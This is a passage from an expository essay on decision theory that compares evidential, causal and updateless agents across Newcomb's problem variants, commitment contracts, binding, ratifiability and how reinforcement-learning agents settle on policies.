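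Both agents refuse a late contract of this kind, but for different reasons. If someone offers each of them $100,000 to sign, the causal agent accepts, because signing loses it only $1,000. The evidential agent declines, and would decline any offer below $490,000. A causal decision theorist will find this refusal as strange as paying to keep the box shut, since signing has no effect on what is inside.

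### A contract for transparent boxes

A contract is more useful to an evidential agent when both boxes are transparent. Without one, the agent takes both boxes whatever it sees, and its expected winnings are $11,000. Suppose that before the prediction, somebody offers it a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes if the second one is full. If it signs, it will leave the $1,000 behind when it sees the million, but it can still take the $1,000 if the second box is empty.

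As before, this policy is worth $990,010 if the predictor is right 99% of the time. An updateful evidential agent would therefore pay up to

990,010 − 11,000 = $979,010

for the contract. A causal agent that expects the predictor to find out what it would do unbound has the same limit, since its signature causes the better forecast.

An updateless evidential agent refuses at any positive price. It would take one box on seeing the million anyway, so it already has the policy that the contract would enforce. (This assumes that the predictor is no more accurate about signers than about anyone else. If signing made the forecast certain, even an updateless agent would pay up to $9,990.)

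The agent has to sign before it sees whether the box is full. Once it has seen a full box, the contract's only effect would be to cost it $1,000. The updateful agent would then refuse to sign even for free, although it would have paid nearly a million dollars to sign just before looking.

### The rule for refusing

An agent should refuse a contract if

expected winnings with the contract − expected winnings without it < price.

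The winnings with and without the contract should both take the predictor's response into account. The winnings without it depend on what the agent would in fact do unbound and on the forecast the predictor would make of that agent. An updateful agent that wrongly expects to leave the $1,000 behind without a contract will think the contract for transparent boxes is worthless. It will refuse to sign, take both boxes when it sees them, and usually get $1,000.

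The rule also gives prices for several earlier cases in which updating costs money. In each case, the agent gets the offer before it observes anything, and any predictor takes the contract into account.

| Problem | What the agent commits itself to | Value unbound | Value bound | Most an updateful evidential agent would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box, 99% accuracy | Take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $0 |
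| Transparent boxes, 99% accuracy | Take one box if it is full | $11,000 | $990,010 | $979,010 |
| Counterfactual mugging, perfect predictor | Pay $100 on tails | $0 | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Termite letter | Don't pay the $100 | −$199 | −$100 | $99 |
| Ten baseball games | Bet on the Yankees | −$7 | $7 | $14 |
| John's red light | Don't pay to rig the device | −$1.09 | $0 | $1.09 |

The figure for John counts only money. If he pays whenever he sees red, he has a 50% chance of seeing red first and paying twice. If the first light is green, he has an 18% chance of seeing red second and paying once. His average cost is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.18 = $1.09, and his chance of torture is the same either way.

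An updateless agent would pay nothing for any of these contracts. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares use this as an argument for their own updateless theory. They point out that causal and evidential agents would both commit to one-boxing if they knew in advance that they would face transparent boxes. But commitments take foresight and can use up resources, so it is better to be an agent that doesn't need them.

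The transparent boxes have been compared to Parfit's hitchhiker. In the version in Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021), a traveler without cash is about to die in the desert. A selfish driver who is very good at predicting people will take the traveler to the city only if he predicts that the traveler will then withdraw $10,000 and give it to him. An updateful agent wouldn't pay after reaching the city, so the driver leaves it in the desert. Carlsmith would be willing to strap on a bomb that blows off an arm if he fails to pay, but he asks why one shouldn't simply pay without the bomb.

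*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls this ability "costless commitment". A causal agent must accept a penalty to limit its options, whereas a functional agent facing an accurate predictor can treat its decision process as if it were a public promise. The paper adds that this works better the more accurate the predictor is. That fits the insurance calculation above. If the predictor is often wrong, a contract it can read helps even an agent that would keep its word without one.

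"Costless" is a slight overstatement, though. An updateful agent can examine each contract and decline the bad ones, whereas an updateless agent has in effect signed every contract that looked good by its prior, even if that prior was poor.

### What if signing is evidence?

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent is equally likely to sign in every hidden state, so signing is no evidence about which state it is in. In their model, signing fills the box even if the hidden state is "empty". We can therefore think of the hidden state as the forecast the predictor would make if there were no contract.

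It would be surprising if this had nothing to do with who signs. People who trust themselves to take one box may see no need for a contract. Suppose that 80% of the agents who would get a full box without a contract refuse to sign, compared with 20% of the others. If an agent refuses and then takes one box, the probability that the box is full is

(0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01) ≈ 0.9975.

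Refusing is now slightly better news than before, so the evidential agent would pay only about $2,500 for the contract. If we swap the two percentages, so that refusing is evidence that the box is empty, the agent would pay about $38,800.

| | Evidential agent's limit | Causal agent's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing is no evidence | $10,000 | $499,000 |
| Refusing suggests a full box | $2,500 | $199,000 |
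| Refusing suggests an empty box | $38,800 | $799,000 |

The evidential agent's refusal to pay $300,000 is quite robust. It would sign at that price only if refusing were more than 42 times as common among agents with an empty box as among agents with a full one. Refusing has little effect on its beliefs because taking one box is already strong evidence that the box is full.

The assumption matters more for the causal agent, even though causal agents aren't supposed to choose acts for their news value. If refusing suggests a full box, this agent values refusing and then taking both boxes at $801,000, so it turns down the $300,000 contract that it signs in the published version. It does so because Everitt and colleagues let all their agents treat past acts as evidence. When the causal agent considers refusing, it looks ahead to the second step, where the refusal is a past act and therefore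 evidence that the box is full. A stricter causal agent would leave the probability of a full box at 50% when comparing the two options, and its limit would stay at $499,000.

The assumption matters most if the boxes are transparent and the agent gets the offer after the prediction but before it looks. The contract can't change the contents now, so an evidential agent has a reason to sign only if signing is good news. Let p be the probability of a full box if it signs, and q the probability if it refuses. The contract is then worth

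[1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)] − [1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q)] = 999,000p − 1,000,000q.

| Chance of a full box if it signs | Chance if it refuses | Value of the late contract |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | −$500 |
| 60% | 40% | $199,400 |
| 99% | 1% | $979,010 |

If signing is no evidence of what was predicted, the agent would have to be paid at least $500 to sign. If the predictor foresaw with 99% accuracy whether the agent would sign, the agent would pay as much to sign as it would have paid before the prediction. A causal decision theorist would consider that payment a pure waste, since it buys an obligation to leave $1,000 in a box whose contents are already fixed. An evidentialist would reply that even if signing costs $500,000, signers leave with $490,010 on average and people who refuse leave with $11,000. This repeats the original dispute about Newcomb's problem, with signing in place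 of the choice of boxes.

The two evidential views can also disagree about contracts. In a variant of the looking problem, someone will open the opaque box in front of the agent whether or not the agent wants to look. Before opening it, they offer the agent a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. The box's contents are already fixed, and signing is no evidence about them. They match the agent's later choice 99% of the time, as in Everitt and colleagues' model.

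The action-evidential agent values looking and taking one box at $500,000, and looking and taking both at $501,000, so it would sign only if paid more than $1,000. The policy-evidential agent values the same two plans at $990,000 and $11,000, so it would pay up to $979,000 to sign. The contract's fine makes the one-box plan time-consistent. Without it, the policy-evidential agent couldn't adopt that plan, because it would take both boxes after looking.

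But these assumptions are inconsistent if the contract works. If everybody who signs takes one box, and the contents match the choice 99% of the time, then 99% of signers must have a full box, so signing is strong evidence that the box is full. An action-evidential agent that knew this, and knew that it would take both boxes if it refused, would also pay up to $979,000. As with the price of not looking, the two views disagree largely because the agent is assumed to predict its own later choices poorly.

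### Should a theory take the blame when no contract is available?

An updateful agent that would pay $979,010 for a contract may never get the chance to buy one, in which case it usually ends up with $1,000. Philosophers disagree about whether this counts against its decision theory.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argue in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003) that such losses needn't be a sign of irrationality. In one of their examples, Satan's Apple, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She may eat any finite number without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden. Meacham assigns the pieces values of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion a value of −10.

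Eve does better to take the piece in front of her, whatever she does about the others. If she takes finitely many others, she gets a little more apple without penalty. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave anyway and might as well have the extra piece. So if she is sure that her present choice won't affect her later ones, she takes every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, which is worse than having no apple at all.

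Eve could avoid this if she could bind herself to taking the first million pieces and no more. Merely planning to stop there doesn't help, because after a million pieces she still has a reason to take the next one. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that agents like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

Meacham generalizes this as the Binding Principle: if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, that result doesn't count against the theory. "Binding" here means having extra options, each of which leads directly to the outcome of some plan. Willpower doesn't count as binding, because an agent that always follows its decision theory will abandon a plan when the theory tells it to, however much willpower it has.

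The contracts above are close to binding in this sense, but they cost money. If the contract for transparent boxes costs $900,000, an updateful evidential agent buys it and expects to keep $90,010. The agent can bind itself but still does much worse than an updateless agent. The principle covers agents that cannot bind themselves, and it is unclear whether it should also cover agents for whom binding is expensive.

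Meacham shows that the Binding Principle would help evidential decision theory in its argument with causal decision theory. When one-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich, two-boxers can reply that evidential agents also do badly with the transparent boxes and the baseball bets. But an evidential agent that could bind itself would commit to one-boxing before seeing the boxes, and to betting on the Yankees before hearing any forecast, so the principle would excuse both failures.

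A causal agent can do poorly even if it can bind itself. Meacham imagines a predictor that makes its forecast before the agent is born. The agent can't influence this forecast, so a causal agent takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay similarly says that causal agents that rewrite their own decision theory will take one box if the prediction comes after the rewriting, but both if it came before. This result is awkward for Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists themselves.

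The principle helps evidential decision theory only if the assumption examined above holds. Suppose the predictor has already decided whether to fill a transparent box. An evidential agent that hasn't looked yet will bind itself only if doing so is evidence that the box is full. Meacham assumes it is, because the predictor foresees the binding. If it weren't, the agent would decline to bind itself even for free, and the principle wouldn't excuse its poor result.

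The same is true of paying to keep the opaque box shut. If binding is no evidence, an action-evidential agent values looking and taking one box at only $500,000 even when it is bound, so it would still rather pay to keep the box shut. This is therefore not a clear case for the Binding Principle, even though an agent that could commit itself to one-boxing for free would seem to have nothing to fear from looking. John is easier to excuse, because before he sees any light he would commit himself to keeping his dollar.

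Meacham rejects the Binding Principle because a problem in which the agent can bind itself is a different problem from one in which it can't. Even if Eve would have been fine had she been able to bind herself, that doesn't excuse a theory's bad advice to her when she can't. Omniscience would also be useful, but we still fault a theory for giving bad advice to people who aren't omniscient.

Meacham accepts a weaker principle: if no decision rule can avoid a certain bad result unless agents bind themselves, that result doesn't count against any particular rule. But this principle doesn't apply to the standard theories' losses, because agents who follow Meacham's cohesive rule avoid them without binding themselves. The rule tells agents to do what they would have bound themselves to do.

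I think Meacham is right about the principle as stated, but a defender of the standard theories has a reply left.

The defender wants a rule for transparent boxes under which agents neither usually end up with only $1,000 nor deliberately leave $1,000 in plain view. If the predictor is accurate, no rule can do this without binding, because the agents who find the million are the ones who would leave the $1,000 behind. Meacham's rule avoids usually ending up with only $1,000 by having agents leave the $1,000 behind.

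Binding avoids this conflict, at least on Schwarz's account in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. Agents who have bound themselves no longer decide anything when they reach the boxes. They carry out the plan like automatons, so they can take one box without ever having made an irrational choice. Schwarz has some sympathy for the view that ideally rational agents need this ability. The $2,000 fine also removes the conflict, but the signer still makes a choice, and the fine makes leaving the $1,000 the better act.

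Neither method helps an agent that hears about the problem too late. Some philosophers therefore suggest committing to one-boxing now, in case a predictor ever turns up. Schwarz objects that this could just as easily backfire. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new problem, so those who would have taken one box in the original get $1,000 and those who would have taken both get $1,001,000.

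Suppose an agent gives probability n to meeting the original predictor and r to meeting the demon, and both are flawless. Binding itself to one-boxing in the original problem is then worth

999,000n − 1,000,000r

more than staying a two-boxer. Even a free contract is worth signing only if the original predictor is slightly more likely than the demon. A commenter on Schwarz's post thinks that it is much more likely, since people often reward those they judge trustworthy and rarely punish them for it. If that is right, the contract is worth having, but the agent needs evidence about the people it is likely to meet before it can put a price on it.

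## What an act still reveals to an agent that knows its own policy

Even in the original Newcomb problem, an agent's act and its policy can provide different evidence if the agent chooses at random or sometimes fails to follow its policy by mistake. An agent that knows its policy may then learn nothing about the opaque box from its act.

MacDermott and colleagues draw the problem as a causal graph in which the agent's decision rule has its own node. One arrow runs from the rule to the act. A separate path runs from the rule to the prediction, and on to the agent's winnings. No arrow joins the act to the prediction, so the act is evidence about the prediction only because it is evidence about the rule. If the agent knows the rule, the act adds nothing:

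P(full | rule, act) = P(full | rule)

In the usual jargon, the rule "screens off" the act from the contents of the box.

In Neal's example, half the participants take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half do so with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the groups apart and predicts one-boxing for everyone in the first and two-boxing for everyone in the second. It correctly predicts the choices of 80% of those who take one box and 80% of those who take both, so to an outsider this looks like an ordinary Newcomb's problem. But a participant who has settled on a probability of 0.8 can work out that the opaque box is full.

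| What the agent knows about itself | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the overall statistics | $800,000 | $201,000 |
| It takes one box with probability 0.8 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| It takes one box with probability 0.2 | $0 | $1,000 |

Once the agent knows which group it belongs to, its act no longer goes with the contents of the box.

Neal points out that this breaks an often unstated condition of Newcomb's problem: given the act, nothing else the agent knows should change how accurate it takes the prediction to be. Nozick kept the problem intact by having the predictor leave the box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal finds this about as reasonable as leaving it empty for anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating.

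Screening off also requires that the predictor can't foresee the act any better than the agent's policy allows. Suppose the agent takes one box if the digits of its phone number add up to an even number. Until it does the sum, the agent considers even and odd equally likely. A predictor that simulates the agent's thoughts in detail could do the sum too, and the act would then be evidence about what is in the box, even for an agent that knew its own odds of taking one box.

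### A box filled with probability p

In a version of Newcomb's problem that Neal attributes to Scott Aaronson, the predictor reads the agent's probability p of taking one box and fills the box with probability p. Bell and colleagues use a similar version because they think it suits artificial agents. A program can make individual choices that nobody can predict, but anyone with its source code can find out the odds.

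The policy is worth

1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p),

since the box is full with probability p and the agent takes the extra $1,000 with probability 1 − p.

| p | Value of the policy | Taking one box, given p | Taking both, given p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,500 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

As with the fallible predictor in the first section, the best policy is p = 1, although taking both boxes pays $1,000 more at any fixed p. A policy is ratifiable if it uses only acts that are best on the assumption that one has that policy. The only ratifiable policy here is p = 0, which is also the worst one. (At p = 1 the agent can't strictly condition on taking both boxes, because it is certain not to. The same $1,000 gap appears at p = 0.999, where it can.)

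The comparison between acts assumes that the agent knows p exactly. If it doesn't, taking one box is evidence that p is high. Let m be the agent's average estimate of p, and Var(p) the variance of that estimate. Then

P(full | one box) − P(full | both boxes) = Var(p) / (m(1 − m)).

One-boxing is the better act if this difference is more than 0.001, because the million is a thousand times the extra $1,000. A little uncertainty about p is enough. An agent that thinks p is equally likely to be 48% or 52% values one-boxing at $500,800 and two-boxing at $500,200. If it learns that p is exactly 50%, it values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. So with the standard payoffs, an evidential agent must know p very precisely before it prefers two-boxing.

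### Tickles and ratifiability

Some evidentialists have used screening off to argue that their theory never recommended one-boxing to a sophisticated agent. This argument is called the "tickle defence". Suppose you feel a tickle in your little finger whenever the predictor has filled the box. Once you know whether you feel the tickle, your choice gives you no further evidence about the box, so you may as well take both.

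Real agents don't get such tickles, but Ellery Eells argued that they have something equivalent, namely knowledge of their own beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets the argument out in steps. Let C be whatever makes the agent predictable, A the act, and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Eells assumed that C can affect a rational agent's choice only by affecting T, so

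P(A | T, C) = P(A | T, not C).

Probabilistic independence is symmetric, so given T, the act is no evidence about C and therefore none about the box. The same reasoning lets an evidential agent pet the kitten in the toxoplasmosis problem.

If an agent never acts at random and T includes everything that determines its choice, then T already settles what it will do. The agent gives the other act a probability of zero, so it can't compare the two. The defence needs an agent that knows its beliefs and desires but doesn't yet know which act they will lead it to choose.

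Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability gets around this by separating the decision from its performance. An agent can decide to take one box and then, through a slip or a change of heart, take both. Jeffrey advised choosing by the news value the agent expects its acts to have once it has decided, instead of the value they have now. If the predictor forecasts decisions with 99% accuracy, the values are:

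| | Then takes one box | Then takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Decides on one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Decides on both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Jeffrey's test compares the two figures in each row. Someone who has decided on one box would do better to take both, so that decision isn't ratifiable, while the decision to take both is. An agent that ranks policies compares $990,000 in the top left with $11,000 in the bottom right, because those are the cases where it does what it decided. Both methods use the same four numbers and the same kind of conditional probability, but Jeffrey's test treats the decision as already known.

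### Deliberating until the correlation disappears

Neither Eells nor Jeffrey explained in much detail how an agent comes to know what it will do. Brian Skyrms tried to model the process and found that it didn't reliably end in two-boxing.

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes and then amends Skyrms's model. Let x be the agent's probability that it will take both boxes. As the agent deliberates, x rises if two-boxing currently has the higher evidential value and falls if one-boxing does. Skyrms also assumed that the act becomes weaker evidence about whether the box is full as the agent becomes surer what it will do. The probability of a full box given one-boxing and the probability given two-boxing therefore become equal in the limit as x approaches 0 or 1.

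Suppose this difference is 3.92x(1 − x), which is 0.98 when the agent is undecided. The two acts have the same value when the difference is 0.001, which happens when x is about 0.026% or 99.974%. An agent that starts between these points becomes steadily more confident that it will one-box, until x stops falling at 0.026%. If x fell any lower, two-boxing would look better and x would rise again. Skyrms described this agent as nearly sure of one-boxing but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

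Huttegger objects that the agent stops deliberating too early. The two acts may have equal value at that point, but the act is still evidence about the box, so the agent has more to learn. In Huttegger's model, the difference between the two probabilities keeps shrinking as deliberation goes on, however sure the agent is of its choice. If the difference starts at 0.98 and halves in each round, one-boxing looks better for the first nine rounds and the agent leans further toward it. In the tenth round the difference drops below 0.001, and from then on two-boxing looks better. The agent eventually becomes certain that it will take both boxes.

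This shows that an evidential agent can reason its way to taking both boxes without adopting causal decision theory. But the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that thinking removes the correlation. An agent that had to choose after nine rounds would take one box. In Eells's own answer to Skyrms, the agent feels an increasing urgency to decide. Huttegger rejects this answer because the agent's urgency has nothing to do with evidential decision theory. The objection is fair, but the speed at which the correlation disappears isn't part of evidential decision theory either.

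David Lewis granted that the tickle defence works for agents who know themselves perfectly, but thought a decision theory should also apply to people who don't. Huttegger replies that we should compare theories at their best, and that causal decision theory is demanding too, since it requires the agent to weigh every relevant causal hypothesis.

The case is harder when an agent believes the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent could ever discover by introspection. Huttegger accepts that this belief needn't be irrational and that the correlation may then survive deliberation. Such an agent doesn't act "with integrity", in Huttegger's phrase, because it thinks something besides its beliefs, desires and decision rule is influencing its choice. This is a natural, if perhaps uncomfortable, thing to believe when the predictor has been right 99% of the time about people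 who had all read the arguments for two-boxing. An evidentialist who wants to keep one-boxing can say that Newcomb's problem was supposed to be like this.

In the simplest version of the model, the agent finishes deliberating certain that it will take both boxes, yet it still gives the million a probability of one half. Huttegger calls this an artefact and offers a version in which the agent ends up sure that the opaque box is empty. That belief is more sensible if the predictor is reliable, but it means that careful deliberation leads the agent to a choice that it expects to yield only $1,000.

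Khan's objection concerns a different problem, Death in Damascus. Death has an appointment to kill Tereza in Damascus or in Aleppo, and has chosen the city by predicting where she will be. Surviving is worth 10 to her, and fleeing to Aleppo subtracts 1.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

A simple evidential agent stays, because Death will probably find it wherever it goes and staying saves the fare. A causal agent that keeps revising its beliefs as it deliberates ends up undecided, with a probability of fleeing slightly below one half. If Huttegger's model reconciled the two theories in general, an evidential agent using it should reach the same undecided state.

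Deliberation usually doesn't lead Tereza to the causal agent's answer. In Newcomb's problem, which act is better depends on the difference between two conditional probabilities, and deliberation reduces that difference to zero. In Tereza's case, it depends on their sum. Fleeing is better if the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays and the probability that Death is there given that she flees add up to less than 0.9. Khan considers the simplest version of the model, in which the two probabilities approach each other at the same speed, so their sum never changes. With a 99% accurate Death it is 0.01 + 0.99 = 1, so Tereza becomes certain that she will stay. She could reach the causal agent's answer only if her beliefs and her inclinations changed at exactly the right relative speeds, which Khan reasonably calls forced.

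### When a coin flip beats every fixed choice

Suppose an agent chooses between two acts, and receives $1 if its act differs from the one that an independent run of its own rule produces. If the rule selects the first act with probability p, the policy is worth

2p(1 − p).

Any fixed choice earns nothing, because both runs do the same thing. A coin flip earns 50 cents on average, which is the most any policy can earn.

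Evaluating acts can't give an agent this reason to flip a coin. Given p, the first act is worth 1 − p and the second is worth p. A mixture is worth a weighted average of the two, which can't exceed the larger. In any problem, if the agent takes its policy as given and compares acts, some single act is at least as good as mixing. At p = 1/2 the two acts tie, so the coin flip is ratifiable, but the agent has no more reason to flip the coin than to pick the first act outright, even though a policy of always picking the first act would earn nothing.

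In that example the best policy at least passes the ratifiability test. Bell and colleagues construct one that doesn't. There are two acts, and p is again the probability of the first:

- The first act pays 1 − 100(p − 1/2)².
- The second act pays −100(p − 1/2)².

The agent gets less reward if it is predictable, and the first act always yields 1 more than the second. The best policy takes the first act with probability 0.505 and has a value of about 0.50. But given any policy, the first act is better, so the only ratifiable policy is to take it every time, which has a value of −24.

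The best mixture and the ratifiable one can also be close without being the same. If Death responds to Tereza's probability of fleeing, and gets the resulting act right 99% of the time when she doesn't randomise, her two acts tie when she flees with probability 0.449. Her expected utility is highest at 0.474, though only by about 0.01. (Khan gives 0.474 as the probability at which the acts tie. With the payoffs above, that appears to be a slip.)

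### What learning agents settle on

A learning agent doesn't need a view on any of this. It tries different acts and repeats the ones that lead to high rewards. Bell and colleagues ask what happens to such an agent when its rewards depend on its policy as well as its acts.

Their example is a self-driving car. Suppose a single car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random, and other drivers don't know which kind of day it is. Careful driving might do better because it avoids accidents, even though journeys take slightly longer. But if thousands of these cars are on the road and other drivers know they are always careful, those drivers will cut in front of them. The daily experiment measures the effect of a careful act while holding the car's reputation fixed.

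They study "value-based" agents, which keep a running estimate of the reward from each act in each situation and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. Their main theorem is that any policy such an agent settles on is ratifiable, provided that in the long run the agent almost always chooses an act it estimates to be best, and that its estimates become accurate for any policy it settles on. If the policy were not ratifiable, some act would yield more reward under it than one the agent was using. The agent's estimates would eventually reflect this, and it would move away from the policy. Standard methods such as Q-learning meet the accuracy condition if the agent keeps trying every act and the environment responds continuously to its policy.

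In Newcomb's problem with the opaque box filled with probability p, such an agent can settle only on taking both boxes. Once its policy has stopped changing, the policy again screens off the act from the box's contents. Occasionally taking both boxes as an experiment is then no evidence about p, and it pays $1,000 more each time.

While the policy is still changing, the agent's records can favour one-boxing instead. Suppose the agent has spent half its time at p = 0.8 and half at p = 0.2. The box was full on 68% of the occasions when it took one box and on 32% of those when it took both, so one-boxing has won more on average. The agent is in the same position as the one that didn't know its own odds, and the advantage of one-boxing disappears as its estimates adjust to a settled policy.

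The theorem is weaker if the agent stops exploring. The agent's estimates then have to be accurate only for the acts it keeps taking, and any policy that always takes the same act meets this condition. An agent that happened to settle on one-boxing early and never took both boxes again could keep getting the million, but that would be luck. It could just as well get stuck on a bad act.

Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the policy and the agent may randomise. But the agent need not reach it:

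- In a version of Death in Damascus where both cities are equally good, the only ratifiable policy is an even coin flip. An agent that takes its favourite act except for a shrinking share of random experiments never flips an even coin, so it can't settle on anything.
- "Softmax" agents choose better-looking acts more often and become more decisive over time. In simulations of a lopsided version of Death in Damascus, they reliably found the right mixture if they became decisive slowly enough. In a specially built problem with three acts, Bell and colleagues prove that they almost surely never settle, because near the only ratifiable policy, learning pushes them away from it.
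- In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the agent's odds, with a loss costing ten times what a win pays, agents of both kinds kept switching between acts in simulations. Bell and colleagues conjecture that they never settle, but have no proof.

An agent that settles on a policy may still settle on a poor one. In a game where the agent plays against its own policy, and matching gives a reward of 2 for one act and 1 for the other, always playing the worse act is ratifiable, and the theorem does not rule out settling on that policy.

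None of this applies to learners that assign values to whole policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners end up with the policy that has the highest evidential value among those they considered. In Newcomb's problem, that policy would be one-boxing.

### Retraining and its alternatives

Separate research on recommender systems and traffic routing, where people change their behaviour in response to the policy a company deploys, draws the same distinction. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a policy "performatively stable" if it is the best policy in the environment it creates, and "performatively optimal" if it earns the most once the environment has responded. A stable policy is in effect a ratifiable one. In one of the paper's examples, the stable policy always takes one act, but a policy that takes the other act a quarter of the time earns more.

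The usual training method is to deploy a policy, gather data, find the best policy for those data, deploy that one, and repeat. This method fails badly in Newcomb's problem. If the first agent always takes only the opaque box, that box is always full, so the best policy for the data is to take both boxes. When the retrained agent takes both, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and taking both is still the best policy for the new data. One round of retraining reduces the agent's winnings from $1,000,000 to $1,000, and further rounds don't restore them.

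Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, observe that earlier work in this field aimed only at stable policies, and they give an algorithm that finds optimal ones. The algorithm deploys slightly different policies, compares what they earn after the environment has responded, and moves toward those that earn more. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing with probability p = 0.51 earns $510,490 on average and p = 0.49 earns $490,510, so the algorithm would increase p. If it held the predictor's behaviour fixed, every increase in p would lower the calculated earnings, so it would reduce p.

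Their guarantee applies only if the environment responds smoothly, the agent visits every situation often enough, and the training includes a bonus for randomness that is large compared with how strongly the environment responds. Newcomb's predictor responds very strongly, so the bonus would have to be big enough to spoil the policy by making the agent choose partly at random. Newcomb's problem is simple enough that climbing towards p = 1 works without the bonus, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the same in complicated problems with strong predictors.

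More recently, *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) relaxed the conditions for stability. It lets the agent draw a policy at random for each episode, and the environment responds to the policy drawn. This mixture of policies is stable if no single policy would have received more reward on average in the environments that the mixture produced. Mandal's method gradually raises the probability of acts that have led to high reward. In problems with only one situation, the mixture of all the policies used along the way can get arbitrarily close to stability, however erratically the environment responds. An agent playing rock-paper-scissors, for example, might cycle through the three moves forever and still be stable on average.

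When a problem has several steps, a policy can also change which situations arise, which weakens this guarantee. Mandal's method can still rule out improvements when each is weighted by how often the agent's current policies reach the situations where it would help. But in some problems, for every mixture there is a better policy that would reach different situations.

Allowing mixtures doesn't help anyone who wants to one-box. In each environment that a mixture produces, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, so a mixture is stable only if it gives one-boxing zero probability. The test for stability still holds the predictor's response fixed when comparing a mixture with an alternative.

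Whether a trained agent behaves as if it judged acts or policies depends on what its training compares. If training compares acts while the policy stays the same, or policies in an environment that has already responded, one-boxing tends to disappear. If it compares what different policies earn after the predictor has responded to each, training favors one-boxing. The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* makes this last kind of comparison. It scores a grid of policies, including mixed ones, and takes one box whenever the predictor is accurate enough for one-boxing to earn more. But its designers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Its success is therefore evidence about the method of evaluation more than about training.

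The source of the reward can matter too. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to maximise a score from an overseer, who bases the score on the expected utility of what the agent did. The agent and the overseer each have a decision theory. Suppose the overseer can't see into the opaque box and scores each act by its evidential value. Taking one box then scores 990,000 and taking both scores 11,000, whatever the box contains. A learner that compares acts one at a time would learn to take one box, because the overseer has already counted the act as evidence.

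## Whether acts and policies answer the same question

An agent that sees $1,000,000 in a transparent box gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Agents with a policy of leaving the $1,000 are far more likely to see the million. Nobody in the debate denies either statement, so perhaps the theories don't conflict. One may be right about which act is best now, and another about which policy is best to have.

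### The case for two questions

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues for this view using distinctions from moral philosophy. Rule consequentialism judges sets of rules by their consequences, and then judges acts by whether they follow the best rules. Under this theory, an act can be right even when another would have had better consequences. An updateless theory has the same structure, with policies in place of rules.

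MacAskill also separates a standard of success from a method for meeting it. In chess, the standard is checkmate, but players mostly rely on advice such as not bringing the queen out too early. Causal and evidential decision theory offer standards for judging acts. MacAskill concludes that functional decision theory is "not playing the same game" because he reads the case for it as mostly about which method an agent should run.

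MacAskill prefers to apply one standard to everything, so that the right act, rule, character or disposition is the one that maximises expected utility. In the causal version, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, perhaps because other people can recognise cooperators and treat them better. An evidentialist can similarly say that, when the boxes are transparent, taking both is the right act after seeing the million, even though leaving the $1,000 was the right policy to have.

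In *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, Cole Wyeth divides the subject into three parts. Action theory is about how to value single acts by an agent that is separate from the rest of the world. Policy theory is about finding the best policy when the environment may respond to the policy itself. Agent theory is about what agent to build, including what its hardware can run. Wyeth thinks the debate between causal and evidential decision theory "looks silly on many levels", partly because evidential decision theory has one sequential version closer to action theory and another closer to policy theory.

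That classification doesn't quite fit the policy-evidential view, because using the remaining plan as evidence about the next act is different from asking which policy would have been best to have all along.

Wyeth doesn't treat the three levels as equals either. If people can choose their policies, Wyeth thinks agent theory should ultimately settle the choice between the other two. Wyeth also doubts that policy theory's assumptions are realistic, because it's unclear why an environment could see an agent's policy but not the program that produces it.

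Abram Demski, who works on updateless decision theory, attributes a simpler version of the two-questions view to the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, based on conversations. In this version, updateless decision theory applies the evidential standard to policies, while ordinary evidential decision theory applies it to acts. Because these are different questions, it would be unsurprising for them to have different answers.

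### Best to have, by which beliefs?

MacAskill's best-known example is Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb, and you will burn to death if you take that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in Left if she predicted that you would take Right, and otherwise left it empty. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict your choices again.

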